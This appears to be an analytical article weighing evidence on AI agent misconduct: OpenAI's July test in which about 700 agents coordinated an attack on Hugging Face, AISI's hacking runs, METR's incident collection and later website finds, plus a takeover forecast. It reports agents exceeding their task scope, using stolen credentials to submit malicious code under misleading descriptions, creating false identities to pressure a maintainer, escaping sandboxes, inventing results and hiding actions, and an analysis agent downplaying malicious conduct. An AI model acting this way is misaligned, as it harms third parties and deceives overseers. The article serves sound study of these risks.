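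The search found only agents that used the board, which matters most when estimating how often agents report problems. Suppose OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, and 1,000 of them wrote in their final answers that their task looked broken, then stopped without using the board. The search would have missed all 1,000, so the reporting rate would be 5% among all the agents but zero in the transcripts it found.

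Selection also changes how common the attack appears. The 700 agents that took part were about 58% of the board's users, but if at least 20,000 agents were launched, they were at most 3.5% of the total. The 58% figure is a better indication of what agents do once they find such a board, and the 3.5% figure is a better indication of what an agent in the test was likely to do.

The transcripts also allow a comparison of the two models. The folder search returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol agents made up about 10% of the board's users. They made up only about 5% of the attackers, which suggests that they were about half as likely as the research model's agents to join the attack. The percentages are approximate, and the two sets of agents may have differed in budget or arrival time.

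Many runs were also incomplete. Besides the agents that all stopped early on July 12, an unknown share of the transcripts seem to end too soon, and most are missing a little activity. The transcripts still cover just over 90% of what agents did on the board. The missing material is a bigger problem for final answers, which were perhaps the agents' most obvious chance to tell OpenAI something. Agents whose runs ended early never wrote one, and Wijk and colleagues did not carefully investigate what agents did when they submitted.

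### Who set the terms of the investigation

OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators. Three topics that METR had earlier recommended for such investigations were out of scope: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The terms therefore excluded much of what is already hard to learn from a single case.

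The Decoder lists the access that METR believes a thorough investigation needs. The July investigators had only part of it.

| What METR recommends | What the July investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, mostly from board users |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
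| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data | Outside the scope |

OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so outsiders can't repeat the test with it. Forlini notes that the company has not published the prompt either. ExploitGym comes with standard prompt templates that companies can change, and the exact wording could affect whether agents stop or ask for help.

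OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public. The investigators had given the company more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to print only 30 word for word. They paraphrased others and say that no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they note it. One of these exceptions is how OpenAI trained and used the research model, which an outsider would most need to know to judge the role of training.

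OpenAI chose the period, controlled the data, could remove text, and will decide whether to invite the same people again. Critics argue that an investigation on these terms is not independent. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. They acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from future investigations affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings. They also credit OpenAI with inviting them back twice and supplying more data when they pointed out gaps.

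The criticism weakens some findings more than others. OpenAI had no reason to want a report of 700 agents attacking another company, so that finding is more credible for having passed its review. The terms give more reason to doubt findings that might reassure readers, such as the claim that the agents were not trying to hide from humans.

### A participant as the analyst

Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although other agents running that model had taken part in the attack. The analysis ran to well over 1,000 pages, and the researchers could check only some of it. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

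The analysis agents also showed poor judgement. An agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a change to Hugging Face's code under a misleading description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change, which the reviewer treated as permission.

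The researchers found no instance of Sol lying to them but can't rule it out. Sol could also miss reports without lying, which would make a count of zero even less informative. If it had an independent 70% chance of finding each report, it would have a 30% chance of missing a single report and a 9% chance of missing both of two. A second model from another developer could check a random sample to estimate roughly how much Sol missed. Motives are harder to check because they depend on interpretation. For example, until their third visit, the researchers thought "PHASEONE" was a project stage, but it was usually an agent's name.

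### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published a case with a known number of runs. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave agents a hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026, using seven models and two simulated networks. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

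| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities to pressure the project's human maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent could clearly contact people, but it did so to deceive them rather than to raise a concern.

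The overall rate across the 122 runs is 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under these conditions would probably lie between about 4% and 15%. But they were not all independent. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate on the challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions it counted to one sustained line of activity. As an illustration, a correlation of 0.05 between runs would reduce the effective sample size to 17 and widen the range to roughly 2% to 30%. The same problem affects the comparison between models, since some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may have led to others.

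Even so, the evidence is much more useful when the total number of runs is known. AISI could say that most runs went as intended, but nobody can tell from the published transcripts whether that was true of the July test. AISI could also look for misconduct in runs where nothing had drawn attention to it.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task, a situation similar to the impossible tasks in July. But in some runs agents took unsanctioned action even though they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks can't be necessary for such behaviour, though they may make it more likely. To estimate how much the mistake contributed, AISI would need to compare how often agents took unsanctioned action with and without the faulty prompts.

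AISI warns that it saw only a few events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere. Ordinary users do not have access to these models without safeguards.

### Collections without a denominator

A list of incidents can show that a behaviour has occurred in several places, but it can't on its own show how common the behaviour is. In May 2026, METR published 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models. The rate would be about one incident in 230 tasks if the agents behind the incidents had completed 10,000 tasks, and about one in 230,000 if they had completed ten million.

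The METR collection is useful evidence that misconduct is not limited to one developer. The kinds of incident The Decoder describes include escapes from sandboxes, invented results and attempts to hide what was done. A single agent could do any of these, so we can't treat the 44 incidents as evidence about groups.

Later discoveries on public websites do involve groups. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a chemistry wiki where agents made nearly 30 edits to help one another with tasks. On text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages, including some about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents also collected access keys that people had left exposed and used them to get public crime figures from an FBI website. Agents could have done this separately, except that one university's public log displayed some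 of their queries along with a user's key.

A new site is not necessarily a new incident, because the researchers attribute much of this activity to a single group of agents, separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The way people searched also makes such overlap likely. Axios reports that one volunteer gave his own AI agent the messages from the German wiki and told it to look for similar names and phrases. That kind of search is more likely to find further traces of the same agents than to find different ones, and it can't find agents that left no public text. By mid-September, volunteers had linked at least 14 sites to agents, but most of the finds were small, many lacked independent confirmation, and most had no known link to a company.

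| Evidence | Number of runs known? | Did it involve groups? |
|---|---|---|
| July attack | No exact figure, only tens of thousands | Yes, about 1,200 agents on one board |
| AISI's tests | Yes, 122 | In part, because later agents used what one had left |
| METR's collection | No | Not established from the incidents described |
| Later website finds | No | Often, though many finds are unconfirmed |

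### How much weight the July case deserves

The artificial setting explains only part of what happened. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* objects to the headlines about "rogue AI" because OpenAI was running a test made up of hacking puzzles. The objection is fair in that the agents were instructed to hack, and the missing safeguards would probably have blocked many of their actions. But many agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of scope. The setting also does not explain well why agents on ordinary research tasks used a wiki in much the same way. And Hugging Face was a real company, so a developer that runs such tests has to worry about them even if its products never behave like this.

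OpenAI also stresses that the conditions differed from those in its products. This is well supported, since the models lacked the safeguards, instructions and review systems that products have. OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that arose from a rare combination of circumstances, but it has not published the number of comparable runs, which would be needed to show that the incident was rare. The full combination may well be rare, but its parts seem less so, given the notes that agents exchanged in May, the alert in June and the German wiki. Although OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, it does not dismiss it, and also calls it a warning shot.

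Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, goes much further in her personal assessment. She regards the attack as a major warning, and perhaps the last clear one. She thinks it was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, and she expects that within about another six months agents will be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. She argues that scale, cooperation, ambition and deception all increased sharply, and that another increase of the same size could be enough.

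This forecast is based on a comparison between two points, and there is no agreed scale for the distance to a takeover. We can't infer from the July attack whether the next step will be as large. Her concern about future warnings is stronger, because it doesn't depend on that forecast. The July agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and left their plans on a board that investigators could read. Agents trying to hide from people might leave much less evidence, so it could be too late to act by the time a second case is this well documented.

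Uncertainty about the rate also matters less for some decisions than for others. Under the cost rule, a safeguard that costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of preventing a $100 million loss is worth buying if the risk of that loss is above 2%. A company that knew only that its risk was between 5% and 50% would know enough to buy it. To choose between spending its next million on repairing broken tests, retraining its models or giving agents a way to contact staff, the company would need to know the cause.
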